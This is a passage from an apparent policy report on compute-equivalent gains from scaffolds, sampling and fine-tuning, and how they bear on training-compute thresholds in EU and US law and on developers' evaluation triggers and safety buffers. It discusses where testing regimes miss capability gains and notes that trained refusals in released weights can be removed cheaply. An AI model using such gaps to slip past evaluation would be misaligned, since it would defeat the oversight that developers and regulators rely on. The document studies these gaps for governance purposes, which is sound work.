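A larger budget did not reliably give a better score. In programming, generating two answers raised the average score by 6.2 points, while generating three and having the model choose one lowered it by 8.6. Most of that loss came from cases where the model failed to name a choice. Keeping the first available answer in those cases turned the loss into a gain of 3.6 points on the same budget. Using the example tests to choose among the same three answers gave a gain of 6.8 points on a smaller budget.

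In mathematics, having the model generate three answers and choose one raised the score by 4 points. No method raised the average score on the two kinds of agent task, but some models failed before they carried out a single plan, so this is weak evidence about the value of planning.

Yang and colleagues do not derive a theoretical limit on these gains. They do measure a ceiling for the answers they collected, using

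success rate = P(at least one answer is correct) × P(the chosen answer is correct, given that one is)

In programming, at least one of the three answers was correct in 457 of 500 cases, and choosing by the example tests gave a correct one in 453. The models solved 419 with a single answer, so perfect selection would have added only 7.6 percentage points. Generating more answers could increase this maximum gain. Yang and colleagues also point out that the results do not form a full curve, because they cover few budgets and the method changes from one budget to the next.

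Measuring full curves takes a lot of compute, so it would help to predict them from smaller runs. In *Predicting Inference-Time Scaling Gains from Labeled Validation-Set Output Statistics*, Zhang and Li (2027) tried to predict how much small models gain when a reward model picks the best of up to 64 answers. They ranked the gains with a correlation of 0.90, using features such as how much the answers vary. But when they left all programming tasks out of the data used to fit an earlier version, its correlation on those tasks was −0.56, and for majority voting it was about zero. The method therefore does not yet replace measurement on a new kind of task.

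### Why the strongest models are hard to convert

Calculating a compute-equivalent gain for a leading 2026 model would require its training compute, a version of the model without the enhancement, and a benchmark on which scores can still improve, but these are mostly unavailable.

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* finds that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose parameter counts, dataset sizes or training duration for several of their largest systems. Outsiders can still estimate training compute, but with less information. In July 2026, the largest training run known to Epoch AI was still that of Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Epoch AI's newer estimates, in *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer*, cover the computing capacity of whole companies rather than the compute used for individual models.

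*My picture of the present in AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives an informal estimate of about 10^27 FLOP each for training Anthropic's Claude Mythos and an OpenAI model code-named Spud. It assumes that each company trained on 300 megawatts of chips for three months at 40% of their maximum speed. None of these inputs is confirmed, and doubling the power or the time would double the result.

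Some training compute estimates are based on benchmark scores, so using them in a baseline curve that predicts scores from compute would be circular. For example, Epoch AI's *Models over 1e25 FLOP* estimates Claude 3 Opus's training compute from its benchmark scores.

Unenhanced versions are scarce because developers rarely release the raw pre-trained model behind a commercial one. Setting a reasoning model to think less doesn't recreate the unenhanced version, because the model keeps its reasoning training. The strongest models also have little room to improve on many benchmarks. AISI found that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 completed nearly all of its longest hacking tasks even with a budget of 2.5 million tokens. Scores that close to 100% make any compute-equivalent gain very imprecise.

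### The two measures on one example

The programming results of Yang and colleagues show how differently the two approaches can describe the same improvement:

| Model | Score | Cost per task |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-OSS-120B, one answer | 91% | $0.025 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, two answers | 97% | $0.052 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, one answer | 93% | $0.028 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, one answer | 99% | $0.013 |

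When GPT-OSS is allowed two answers, it beats Opus 5.5. By the lower-bound method, the compute-equivalent gain from the second answer is therefore greater than the ratio of Opus's training compute to GPT-OSS's. Anthropic has not published Opus's training compute, but if it was 100 times that of GPT-OSS, the gain would be over 100x. However, the test environment lacked a software library that some of Opus's programs needed. With the library installed, Opus scores 99%, GPT-OSS no longer beats it, and the method no longer gives a lower bound.

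Comparing scores with costs supports more modest conclusions, without guessing about training. Generating a second answer adds 6 points and doubles the price, while DeepSeek's model scores higher at a quarter of the price.

In mathematics, no cheap model reached Opus's 95%, so the lower-bound method gives no result. DeepSeek's model scored 87% when it chose among three answers, at $0.176 per task, compared with $0.103 for Opus. Such dollar figures go out of date whenever prices change. At DeepSeek's off-peak rate, for example, its cost falls to about $0.088, making it cheaper than Opus but still less accurate.

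Anyone with access to a model can repeat such a measurement if the original testers report their limits, but many do not. Of 61 published sources that McFadyen and colleagues checked, 42 gave no token budget and 28 did not state how many answers the model could submit. Even a single score is more useful with its token count. In *AnalogLayoutWorld* (2026), a test of chip layout design, GPT-6 Astra scored 0.75 with 11 million tokens per task and the open model GLM-5.3 scored 0.48 with 35 million, so GLM's lower score was not due to a smaller budget.

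The main disadvantage of these curves is that they lack a common unit for comparing improvements across benchmarks. FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam scores both improved by about 12 points, but the curves don't show whether these advances are equally large. The number of times more tokens an older model needs to match a newer one could serve as a common unit. However, that ratio has the same weakness as a compute-equivalent gain, because a tiny improvement would look enormous on a flat curve like HealthBench's.

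Regulators cannot directly use a score measured with an inference budget of 10 million tokens to adjust a legal threshold set in training FLOP. They would have to convert the score to equivalent training compute or write a rule about the score itself.

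## Training-compute thresholds in law

Several laws impose duties on developers of models trained with more than a set amount of compute. Under these laws, regulators count the operations used in training and do not multiply the total by a compute-equivalent gain. A model just below a threshold therefore stays below it even if a prompt, tool or scaffold makes it perform as well as one trained with ten times as much compute.

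### The EU's threshold

The EU AI Act has a category for "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". Their developers must evaluate them, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and maintain good cybersecurity. A model falls into this category if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models, and the law presumes this of any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP of cumulative compute.

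The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how the Commission interprets this rule. They are not binding on developers, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them, which includes fines from August 2026. Developers must estimate a model's total compute before the main pre-training run starts and notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that the model will cross the threshold. The Commission accepts estimates with an error of up to 30%.

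A developer can use measured or forecast benchmark results to argue that a model above the threshold is exceptional and lacks the capabilities in question. The Commission advises developers to include other relevant information, such as the tools they expect the model to use. The Commission can also put a model below the threshold in the category if its capabilities or impact are equivalent. A small model with powerful enhancements can therefore still be included, but only if the Commission finds out about it.

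The Commission can also change the threshold through a delegated act, a type of secondary legislation, to account for developments such as better algorithms. It had not done so when it published the guidelines in July 2025.

### The state laws in the US

California's SB 53 applies to "frontier models", general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 operations. According to the copy of the law in AGORA, a database of AI policy documents (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025), every developer of a frontier model must publish a basic transparency report and report critical safety incidents. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and summarise their risk assessments.

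New York's RAISE Act originally combined the same 10^26 threshold with a requirement that the compute had cost more than $100 million, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* (2026). Lawmakers then replaced much of the text. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law* explains that large developers are now those with revenue above $500 million, as in California, and that enforcement starts in January 2027. The amended bill published by the New York State Senate defines a frontier model in almost the same words as SB 53.

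Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315, which covers models trained with computing power above a specified threshold, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Illinois Governor signed Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315)* (2026). Most of its duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in revenue, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026). The law takes effect in January 2027, and its main duties for large developers start a year later. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the three states have in effect created a national standard, since developers will offer their models in all of them.

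### What counts as training compute

The EU's general rule is that developers should count all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities before deployment, but the Commission makes several exceptions. California and New York list fewer activities:

| Use of compute | EU | California and New York |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pre-training | Counts | Counts |
| The developer's own fine-tuning | Counts | Counts |
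| Reinforcement learning | Not named, but any compute that updates the parameters counts | Counts |
| Generating private synthetic data | Counts, including discarded samples | Not named |
| Generating public synthetic data | Does not count | Not named |
| Training a teacher model for distillation | Does not count | Not named |
| Training a reward model | Does not count | Not named |
| Answering users after release | Does not count | Does not count |

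Synthetic data is text or other training material that a model has produced. If a developer generates 100 private synthetic samples and trains on the best 10, the Commission counts the compute used to generate all 100. By the same logic, the answers a model generates during reinforcement learning should probably count too, although the guidelines don't address this directly.

These details can decide whether a model crosses the threshold. Suppose a developer uses 8 × 10^24 FLOP for pre-training, 1.6 × 10^24 for reinforcement learning and 1 × 10^24 to generate private data. The total is 1.06 × 10^25, so the EU presumes systemic risk. If the developer had used public synthetic data instead, the total would be 9.6 × 10^24, which is below the threshold.

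Distillation, in which a small student model learns from a larger teacher, is a bigger omission. Suppose a teacher took 5 × 10^25 FLOP to train. It then generates private training text using 4 × 10^23 FLOP, and training the student on that text takes another 2 × 10^24. The student's total is 2.4 × 10^24 FLOP, even though its teacher's training compute was five times the threshold.

Prompts, scaffolds and extra samples after release don't add to the training-compute total under any of these laws. Fine-tuning a model to use a tool does, but usually by less than 1%.

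### When someone else modifies the model

A company that modifies another developer's model can become responsible for the result under EU law. The Commission's test is whether the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute. If the company doesn't know that figure and can't estimate it, it compares the modification's compute with a third of the relevant legal threshold. For a model with systemic risk, a third of the threshold is about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP.

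The Commission expects a modification of this size to change the model's capabilities or risks significantly. It made the test relative because the same fine-tuning data takes more compute to process on a larger model, and it did not want to discourage people from modifying small ones. It acknowledges that few modifications currently meet the test.

None of the enhancements in the 2023 survey used close to a third of the original model's training compute. Minerva's fine-tuning used the most, at about 10%, and Toolformer's used only 0.1%. Someone could repeat a modification of Toolformer's relative size more than 300 times before reaching a third. The threshold is more relevant to some newer models. Post-training for Cursor's Composer 2.5 took more than five times as much compute as pre-training, so a company that did this much post-training on someone else's model would easily exceed a third.

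The one-third test does not apply to the original developer. The Commission treats that developer's later training as part of the same model's lifecycle and counts its compute toward the model's total. A model released at 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP could therefore cross the threshold through another round of reinforcement learning.

SB 53 is less clear about modified models. Its compute total includes the original training run and later fine-tuning, so any modified version of a frontier model would be above 10^26 operations. But it defines a frontier developer as someone who has used, or intends to use, that much compute to train the model, so a person who spends a few thousand dollars fine-tuning a downloaded model would probably not qualify.

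### How a compute-equivalent gain would change the thresholds

A regulator could account for enhancements by multiplying each model's training compute by its compute-equivalent gain. Dividing the threshold by the same gain has the same effect. The table applies both methods to a model trained with 3 × 10^24 FLOP and the EU's threshold of 10^25:

| Gain | The model counts as | Or the threshold falls to |
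| --- | --- | --- |
| 1.3x | 3.9 × 10^24 | 7.7 × 10^24 |
| 5x | 1.5 × 10^25 | 2 × 10^24 |
| 30x | 9 × 10^25 | 3.3 × 10^23 |

Epoch AI gives a typical range of 5x to 30x for the surveyed enhancements. This model would cross the threshold with any gain above about 3.3x. For chain-of-thought prompting alone, the estimates include medians of 1.4x and 3x and a lower bound of 9x, so the model's legal status would depend on which estimate the regulator accepted.

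A threshold of 3.3 × 10^23 FLOP would be very low. GPT-3, from 2020, used about 3.15 × 10^23 FLOP, just under that. The European Commission lists the training compute of eight unnamed models with roughly a billion parameters each, and two of them, at 3.7 × 10^23 and 6.5 × 10^23, would be above the threshold. The EU would then presume that some of the smallest language models on the market are as capable as the most advanced.

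The Commission also uses 10^23 FLOP as a rough test of whether a model is general-purpose. The systemic-risk threshold is currently 100 times higher. Lowering it 30-fold would leave it only about three times higher and nearly eliminate the distinction between the two categories.

With a compute-equivalent gain of 5x, a model trained with 2 × 10^25 operations would match one trained without the gain at the 10^26 threshold in California and New York. That figure is just below the outside estimate of the original GPT-4's training compute. With a gain of 30x, the figure would fall to 3.3 × 10^24, and the model in the table would still be slightly below it.

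Both methods can also count the same enhancement twice, because lawmakers chose these thresholds with real models in mind, and those models had already been through some post-training. Suppose the typical model at 10^25 FLOP had enhancements worth 5x, and a new model trained with 3 × 10^24 FLOP has enhancements worth 30x. The new model's relative advantage is only 6x, so it should count as 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP instead of 9 × 10^25. A regulator would therefore need to know the gain of both the new model and the models the threshold was based on.

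### The case for an adjustment

A fixed threshold misses models that improve a lot with little additional compute. In a joint post, writers from Epoch AI and Google DeepMind use OpenAI's o1 as an example. It scored 77% on GPQA Diamond, compared with 48% for GPT-4o, and 95% on MATH Level 5, compared with 50%. They think the additional training probably took less than 10% of GPT-4o's pre-training compute, though OpenAI has not confirmed this.

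If a model used 5 × 10^24 FLOP in pre-training and another 10% in post-training, its legal total would be 5.5 × 10^24 FLOP, well below the EU's threshold. With a compute-equivalent gain of about 9x, as Epoch AI estimated on GPQA Diamond, the model would perform on that benchmark like an ordinary model trained with 4.5 × 10^25 FLOP, which is well above the threshold.

Cheap enhancements also increase the number of people who can make a model more dangerous. Davidson and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute for training GPT-4 cost about $50 million, which few organisations could afford. Fine-tuning sometimes costs less than 0.01% as much as pre-training, or under $5,000 for a model of that size. An enhancement might make a model better at every task, including writing phishing emails, or at only one dangerous task.

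California's legislature anticipated part of this problem in SB 53, which states that models from smaller companies or behind the frontier may pose catastrophic risks in the future, and that new legislation may then be needed.

### Why regulators could not easily use the gains

A legal adjustment needs one number per model, but gains vary widely between tasks. Davidson and colleagues estimated that Minerva's fine-tuning and voting produced a gain of a factor of 6 on one mathematics benchmark and 1.2 million on another. Using the highest gain would put almost every model above the threshold, while using an average could miss a model that is dangerous at only one task. A regulator could measure the gain on dangerous tasks alone, but that requires test scores, which it could use directly instead.

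Accounting for several gains at once is no easier. If five enhancements worth 5x each multiplied in full, a model trained with 3.2 × 10^21 FLOP, about a hundredth of GPT-3's training compute, would reach the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP in effective compute. Nobody has measured combined gains well enough to put a more realistic number in a law.

The gain also depends on who uses the model. One customer may ask it simple questions, while another runs it inside a scaffold with 100 attempts per task. The developer controls neither use, and the second may involve a technique invented after the model's release. The EU wants an estimate before pre-training begins, but developers cannot estimate the gain from future enhancements at that point. If the regulator instead updated the gain after release, a model could become subject to new duties without any change to its parameters, and the developer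 could not recall copies that users had already downloaded.

A gain is much harder to check than training compute. The Commission's 30% margin of error for training compute is small compared with the uncertainty in most published gains, which can differ by a factor of ten depending on the baseline. Developers close to the threshold would have a strong incentive to choose a baseline that makes their gain look small.

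These objections apply most strongly to giving each model its own multiplier. A regulator could still lower the threshold for all models by a modest factor, such as 3 or 5, to allow for enhancements. Choosing that factor would require a rough judgement about how many extra models are worth examining, but not an accurate estimate of any model's gain.

### Relative and absolute risk

Whether even a general reduction makes sense depends on the threshold's purpose. The EU's category is relative, since it covers models that match or exceed the most advanced ones, and the Commission expects the required capability level to change over time.

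An enhancement that improves every model equally doesn't move a small model closer to the most advanced ones. The largest training run known to Epoch AI in July 2026 used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, roughly 170 times as much as the 3 × 10^24 model above. A 5x gain for both models leaves that ratio unchanged. For a category defined relative to the most advanced models, the gain matters only if the smaller model benefits more than the larger ones.

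The case for lowering the threshold is stronger if the aim is to prevent a fixed amount of harm. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. An enhancement that lets a small model help someone make a biological weapon is just as dangerous even if larger models have improved too.

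California's law defines catastrophic risk in absolute terms, but it also requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend each year, from January 2027, whether to update the definition of a frontier model so that it applies to models at the frontier. Those updates could raise the compute threshold as training runs grow, even as post-training enhancements make models below it more capable.

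The department must also consider whether developers can tell in advance if the law will apply to them, whether the test is simple, and whether outsiders can verify the result. A test based on compute-equivalent gain does badly on all three criteria.

### Is training compute still a useful filter?

Heim and Koessler's *Training Compute Thresholds* defends compute as a first filter because developers can calculate it early, outsiders can verify it, and it correlates with capability and risk. The paper argues that crossing a threshold should lead to notification, evaluation and risk assessment, and that the results, rather than compute, should guide which safety measures a developer must take.

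Some false alarms are acceptable in a filter of this kind, because a harmless model above the threshold only undergoes an unnecessary assessment, while a dangerous model below it may never be assessed. Heim and Koessler's argument therefore supports setting the threshold somewhat low if each assessment costs little, though the total cost rises as more developers have to carry one out.

Hooker is more critical in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). She argues that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly, and that current thresholds are likely to fail because policymakers overestimate how well anyone can predict the capabilities of larger models. She recommends thresholds that adjust as the field changes and measures of risk that include more than compute. Counting compute-equivalent gains toward a threshold would address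 her point that small models can catch up with larger ones, but it would also make the law depend on a second uncertain relationship, between enhancements and compute.

Ord's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) raises a different problem. If developers improve models mainly by using more compute for each answer, training compute becomes a poor guide to what the models can do. In the AI Security Institute's results on hacking tasks, for example, a larger token budget alone raised the length of task that the best models could reliably complete from about 2 hours to 14.

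Ord distinguishes inference after a model's release from inference that developers use during training, for example to generate reasoning that a model then learns from. The EU already counts some of the compute used for inference during training, but no training threshold can capture inference after release.

The joint post by Epoch AI and Google DeepMind writers identifies three weaknesses in current thresholds:

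- A FLOP of reasoning training can improve a model far more than a FLOP of pre-training, so adding them together is misleading.
- Regulators often leave out compute for teachers, synthetic data and reward models. DistilBERT, an early distilled model, kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with 3% of the training compute.
- Tools, scaffolds and inference budgets change what a model can do after training.

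The writers still think compute can help identify which models deserve scrutiny, which is close to Heim and Koessler's position. But they doubt that periodically lowering the threshold would be enough. That could work if the only change were more efficient pre-training algorithms, but it works less well when the training process itself is changing and nobody knows how much each new part contributes.

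The first weakness may partly diminish as developers use more compute for reasoning training. The writers estimate that this compute had been growing about tenfold every three to five months, compared with four- to fivefold a year for pre-training. Its growing share would raise the legal total, because all three laws discussed above count the developer's own reinforcement learning or any compute that updates the parameters. Such a large improvement would then no longer come from a small addition to the total. The other two weaknesses would remain, because the laws don't count the compute involved, however much of it developers use.

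### Other criteria

The main alternatives to a compute-equivalent gain are testing models directly, counting more kinds of compute, and regulating companies instead of individual models.

| Criterion | Can developers know it before training? | Does it reflect cheap enhancements? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Training compute | Approximately | No |
| Training compute times the gain | No | Yes, but with large errors |
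| A broader count of compute | Partly | Only if they use a lot of compute |
| Capability tests | No | Yes, if testers use the enhancements |
| Company revenue | Approximately | No |

Capability tests are the most direct option, because a tester can give the model tools, a good scaffold and a large token budget and see what it can do. EU law already allows for this, since the Commission may add benchmarks and other indicators to the compute threshold. But tests are expensive, their results depend on the tester's skill, and a model that passes today may become more capable with a later scaffold. Davidson and colleagues therefore suggest that decisions about releasing a model should consider future enhancements as well as current capabilities. Restrictions would then begin below the level of capability currently thought to be dangerous.

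This puts much of the responsibility on the developer deciding whether to release the model, which makes sense if thousands of people could later enhance it. A developer that offers a model only through its own service can still limit the model's tools or withdraw access, but it loses most of that control once people can download the parameters.

A regulator cannot thoroughly test every model, so it still needs a way to choose which ones to examine. It could choose most of them by training compute and add others when users or researchers report unexpected capabilities. The EU's procedure allows something similar, since its scientific panel can alert the Commission to a model below the threshold.

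A broader count of compute could include the teacher and the reward model. In the distillation example above, this would raise the student's total from 2.4 × 10^24 to 5.24 × 10^25. The count would then reflect where the student's abilities came from, but it could overstate them. If the teacher had ten students, the full 5 × 10^25 would be added to each one's total, even that of a tiny model for mobile phones. If the teacher belongs to another company, the student's developer may also not know how much compute went into it. Even a broader count of training compute would not include improvements from better prompts.

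Revenue is easier to verify than test scores or compute, but California, New York and Illinois use it only to decide which developers above the compute threshold have the heavier duties. A company with $50 billion in revenue whose best model was trained with 3 × 10^24 FLOP would have no duties under California's SB 53, whatever enhancements it added with little compute. A company with $100 million in revenue and a model trained with 2 × 10^26 FLOP would have only the lighter duties.

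The same applies to the annual independent audits that, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), distinguish Illinois from the other two states. Only large frontier developers need these audits, so a company must have trained a large enough model before the requirement applies to it.

The joint post mentions regulation at the level of organisations as a way to avoid disputes about which compute to count. A law could, for example, require any company that spends enough on AI to assess all its models, including small ones with many enhancements. Such a law would still not cover someone who downloads a model and enhances it for a few thousand dollars.

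## Effective-compute triggers and safety buffers in developers' policies

AI developers also write their own rules about when to test a model for dangerous capabilities and what to do if the tests find any. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve companies with such a policy. Unlike the laws, some early versions of these policies counted better algorithms as well as raw training compute.

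Testing a model thoroughly takes a lot of work, because the testers may have to fine-tune it and build tools for it. A developer can't repeat this after every change, so it needs a rule for deciding when the last results are out of date. It can test again after a set increase in effective compute, since a much larger or better-trained model will probably be more capable. It can also do so after a set period, since people keep finding new ways to use the same model.

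### What effective compute leaves out

Effective compute is training compute adjusted for better methods. If a new method halves the compute needed to reach a given level of performance, a model trained using that method with 10^26 FLOP has an effective compute of 2 × 10^26 FLOP.

In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic (2023) defined effective compute as roughly the compute it would have taken to train a model without improvements to pre-training or fine-tuning techniques. It proposed tracking this with capability measures such as cross-entropy loss on a test set, which is lower when a model predicts text better. Loss is convenient because it falls fairly smoothly as compute increases, but it misses many post-training enhancements. Giving a model a calculator or a scaffold, or taking a vote among 100 of its answers, can raise its benchmark score without changing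 how well it predicts text.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) also used the term "effective compute" but did not define it, so a doubling of effective compute may not have meant the same thing at the two companies.

### How the rules have changed

| Policy | Compute trigger | Time or event trigger | Safety buffer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic, September 2023 | Every 4x | Every 3 months | 6x |
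| OpenAI, December 2023 | Above 2x | A major algorithmic breakthrough | No fixed size |
| Anthropic, October 2024 | Every 4x | Every 6 months of enhancements | No fixed size |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | None | A new model or a significant change | No fixed size |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | None | A report every 3 to 6 months | No fixed size |

Google DeepMind's first Frontier Safety Framework reportedly set an interval of 6x, also with a time limit.

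According to the change log of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic lengthened its testing interval from three months to six because the shorter interval had forced teams to prioritize frequent tests over more thorough ones. It dropped the 6x buffer because the science of evaluation was not mature enough to predict how large a buffer should be. The 2024 version instead required testers to match the effort expected of potential attackers and to estimate informally how further scaling and research would affect the results.

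Anthropic dropped the 4x trigger in version 3.0 of its policy, a complete rewrite that took effect in February 2026. It now publishes regular Risk Reports on all its publicly deployed models and some internal ones, plus a separate analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed. It argues that nobody can yet specify in detail, in advance, which tests will show that a model has crossed a risk threshold. In 2023, Anthropic committed to pause training if a model crossed a threshold before its safeguards were ready, but it now commits to delays only in certain competitive situations.

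Anthropic's 2026 policy still uses a form of effective compute to describe the speed of AI progress. In one example, compute and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a year, giving a ninefold "effective scaleup". This measure helps define when AI has dramatically accelerated AI research, but it does not determine when Anthropic tests a model.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has no compute trigger either, and its change log omits the removal of the 2x rule. The document notes that advances in reasoning can unlock new capabilities with less training than before, which would make any compute trigger less reliable. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) still described the framework as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. OpenAI's separate *Frontier Governance Framework* deals with legal requirements and does depend on compute thresholds in law.

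### How large a buffer would need to be

A safety buffer is the gap between the level at which protective measures start and the level thought to be dangerous. Anthropic chose 6x in 2023 so that the buffer would be larger than the 4x interval between tests. An invented example shows how the two numbers work together:

1. A model would become dangerous at an effective compute of 6 × 10^26 FLOP, so the developer designs its tests to give a warning at 10^26.
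2. A model just below 10^26 passes. Training continues, and the next test comes at just under 4 × 10^26.
3. The model fails this test, but it is still below the dangerous level. The developer can pause training or put stronger safeguards in place.

At the second test, the model is only a factor of 1.5 below the dangerous level. Suppose that just before this test, someone had found an enhancement that the earlier test did not include. A gain of 1.3x would bring the model to the equivalent of 5.2 × 10^26, still below the dangerous level. A gain of 5x would bring it to 2 × 10^27, more than three times that level, and a gain of 30x would bring it to 1.2 × 10^28. Even METR's improvements to its agents, worth very roughly 2x, would push the model past the dangerous level.

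To be safe in the worst case, the buffer must be at least as large as the interval multiplied by the gain:

| Gain from a new enhancement | Buffer with a 2x interval | Buffer with a 4x interval | Buffer with a 6x interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 2x | 4x | 6x |
| 1.3x | 2.6x | 5.2x | 7.8x |
| 5x | 10x | 20x | 30x |
| 30x | 60x | 120x | 180x |

Testing more often helps, but with a gain of 30x, even testing at every 2x increase in effective compute requires a buffer ten times as large as Anthropic's. With Anthropic's 6x buffer, a model with only a fifth of the effective compute at the warning level could become dangerous, because a 30x gain would raise it to six times that level.

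Large buffers can lead developers to adopt protective measures too early. At the ninefold annual growth in Anthropic's example, a developer with a 6x buffer would start these measures about 10 months before reaching the dangerous level, and one with a 120x buffer would start about 26 months before. If the gain turned out to be 1.3x, most of those measures would have been premature.

The relevant gain is also smaller than the total gain from all enhancements, because good testers already use the best techniques they know. A typical unexpected gain between two tests is therefore probably well below 30x, though a new kind of training could produce a larger one. In 2023, Anthropic asked whether a model could become dangerous with extra post-training that cost less than 1% of its total training cost. Most techniques in the 2023 survey fit within that limit. But fine-tuning a small model on a larger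 model's explanations took about 2.5% of the original training compute, and Davidson and colleagues estimated the gain at about 10x. Reinforcement learning for DeepSeek-R1 took about 20% of the original training compute.

### Enhancements that arrive after training

Suppose a developer finishes training a model in January, and in February someone publishes a scaffold with a gain of 5x. The scaffold changes neither the model's training compute nor its loss on a test set, so a trigger based on either would never lead to a new evaluation. A three-month timer would require one by April, and a six-month timer by July.

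A developer could try to fix the compute trigger by counting the scaffold's gain as effective compute. A 5x gain would then trigger a new test under a 2x or 4x rule, but not under a 6x rule. Under the 4x rule, it would take six gains of 1.3x to trigger a test, even if they multiplied in full. As with a regulator's adjustment, the developer would also need test scores to measure the gain, and could use those scores directly.

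This is why Anthropic had a timer as well as a compute trigger in 2023, explicitly to monitor improvements in fine-tuning and tools. A timer doesn't require an estimate of the gain, and it catches small improvements that add up, but gains can build up before it runs out. SaferAI's rough trend of a tenfold gain a year would mean about 1.8x in three months and 3.2x in six. Both exceed the factor of 1.5 left in the worst case above, so lengthening the timer from three months to six made a fixed 6x buffer harder to defend.

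An event trigger can be faster. OpenAI described a scenario in 2023 in which its staff discover a much more effective prompting technique. They revise their forecast and now expect a model still in training to reach the "critical" level of cybersecurity risk within six months, so OpenAI stops developing the model until it has adequate safeguards. An event trigger works only if someone notices the technique and recognises its importance, and many enhancements come from outside the company.

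A regular schedule and an event trigger therefore complement each other. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, OpenAI uses both for its most capable models under EU rules. It considers whether to update its reports on these models at least every six months, and it must revise a report if post-training changes a model's capabilities.

OpenAI runs automated tests on each model its framework covers and adds slower studies, such as laboratory trials or work with outside experts, when it needs more evidence. Developers could run similar automated tests every month with the latest scaffolds and do a full round of testing only if scores rise noticeably.

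### A fixed number or better tests

The main advantage of a numerical buffer is that the developer commits to it before seeing the results. Without a number, a company under commercial pressure can decide afterwards that a worrying score still leaves a large enough safety margin. A buffer also allows for techniques that nobody has invented yet and gives the company time to improve its security. Anthropic expected in 2023 that, because of its buffer, it would usually not have to withdraw a model if later tests revealed more capability.

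But it is very hard to check whether a test gives warning at 6x less effective compute than a model would need to be dangerous. The developer would need to know how performance on the dangerous task rises with effective compute, including for models it has not trained yet. This is the baseline problem again, with fewer data points, since no one publishes scores on weapons-related tests for a whole family of models. If performance rises suddenly at some scale, a buffer that looked like 6x could be only 2x.

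Testing with the best available enhancements avoids this conversion. OpenAI tries to approximate what a capable attacker could get out of a model by testing it with the most powerful settings, the best available scaffolds and a version that almost never refuses. It still treats each round of tests as a lower bound on the model's capabilities, because scaffolds keep improving, and it reassesses the tests when techniques change.

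These tests are better evidence of present capability than any multiple of training compute, but they cannot measure the effect of future techniques. Developers therefore still need some margin, which they now set by judgement. OpenAI starts work on safeguards when a model seems likely to cross a threshold, without waiting for a formal decision. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a similar approach to Astra. The company had only preliminary evidence that the model might reach the critical level in cybersecurity, but this evidence and a security incident made stronger safeguards during training more urgent.

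A developer could base the safety margin on measurements without converting them to compute. It could test the same older model every six months with the best scaffold available at the time. If the model's success rate on hacking tasks rose from 20% to 35% between two consecutive tests, the developer would have a reason to start protective measures at least 15 percentage points below the score it considers dangerous. Future improvements could be larger, and the same number of points can mean different things at different scores, but outsiders could at least examine the evidence for the margin.

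### Released and stolen weights

All these rules work best when a model runs only on the developer's own servers or those of its partners. In 2023, Anthropic planned that if later tests showed such a model was more capable than expected, it would stop offering the model to new customers and, in an emergency, add safeguards for existing ones. Neither step affects someone who has a copy of the weights (the model's parameters). The developer can test its own copy, but it cannot test or recall every version that other people have made.

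The buffer for released weights therefore has to cover every enhancement people might add over the model's useful life, not just those that appear before the next test. At SaferAI's figure of tenfold a year, two years of enhancements would multiply effective compute by 100. That is probably too high for a single model, because an old model can only be improved so far, but even a tenfold gain would exceed Anthropic's original buffer.

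Safeguards built into the model don't reduce the size of the buffer by much. Anthropic noted in 2023 that someone with the weights could almost certainly remove a model's trained refusals for less than 1% of its training cost. It therefore ignored these refusals when it classified a model's capabilities. It also required tests of released weights to include modified versions, and warned that these tests might be difficult or impossible for a model with dangerous capabilities to pass. OpenAI also fine-tunes models in its tests if it plans to release the weights, and treats the release as a significant change that can require a new assessment.

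A developer that plans to publish a model's weights can at least offer the model through its own service first, for example for six months. It can then see which enhancements users find and repeat its tests before making a decision it can't reverse. This won't reveal every enhancement, because users of a hosted model usually can't change its parameters freely.

A developer has no such choice once its model is stolen, so it needs strong security before the model becomes dangerous. METR suggests a safety margin partly because the developer improves the model between tests and malicious outsiders could improve a stolen copy. In 2023, Anthropic committed to having stronger security in place before it trained a model at the next risk level. OpenAI planned to strengthen its security if it merely forecast that a model would reach "high" risk.

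Compute also limits what a thief can do with stolen weights. A scaffold such as LATS needs far more inference compute than generating a single answer, and a small group may not have enough chips to run a large model. But a thief who needs only one success can use far more compute on a single task than an ordinary user would, and can keep the weights until better techniques appear.

The most difficult case is a model that passes its tests, receives only basic protection and is then stolen. If a later enhancement makes it dangerous, the developer can better secure its next model but can do nothing about the stolen one. A large buffer is therefore easier to justify when deciding how to secure a model's weights or whether to release them than when deciding how to manage a hosted model, because the developer can still respond to new test results on a hosted model.
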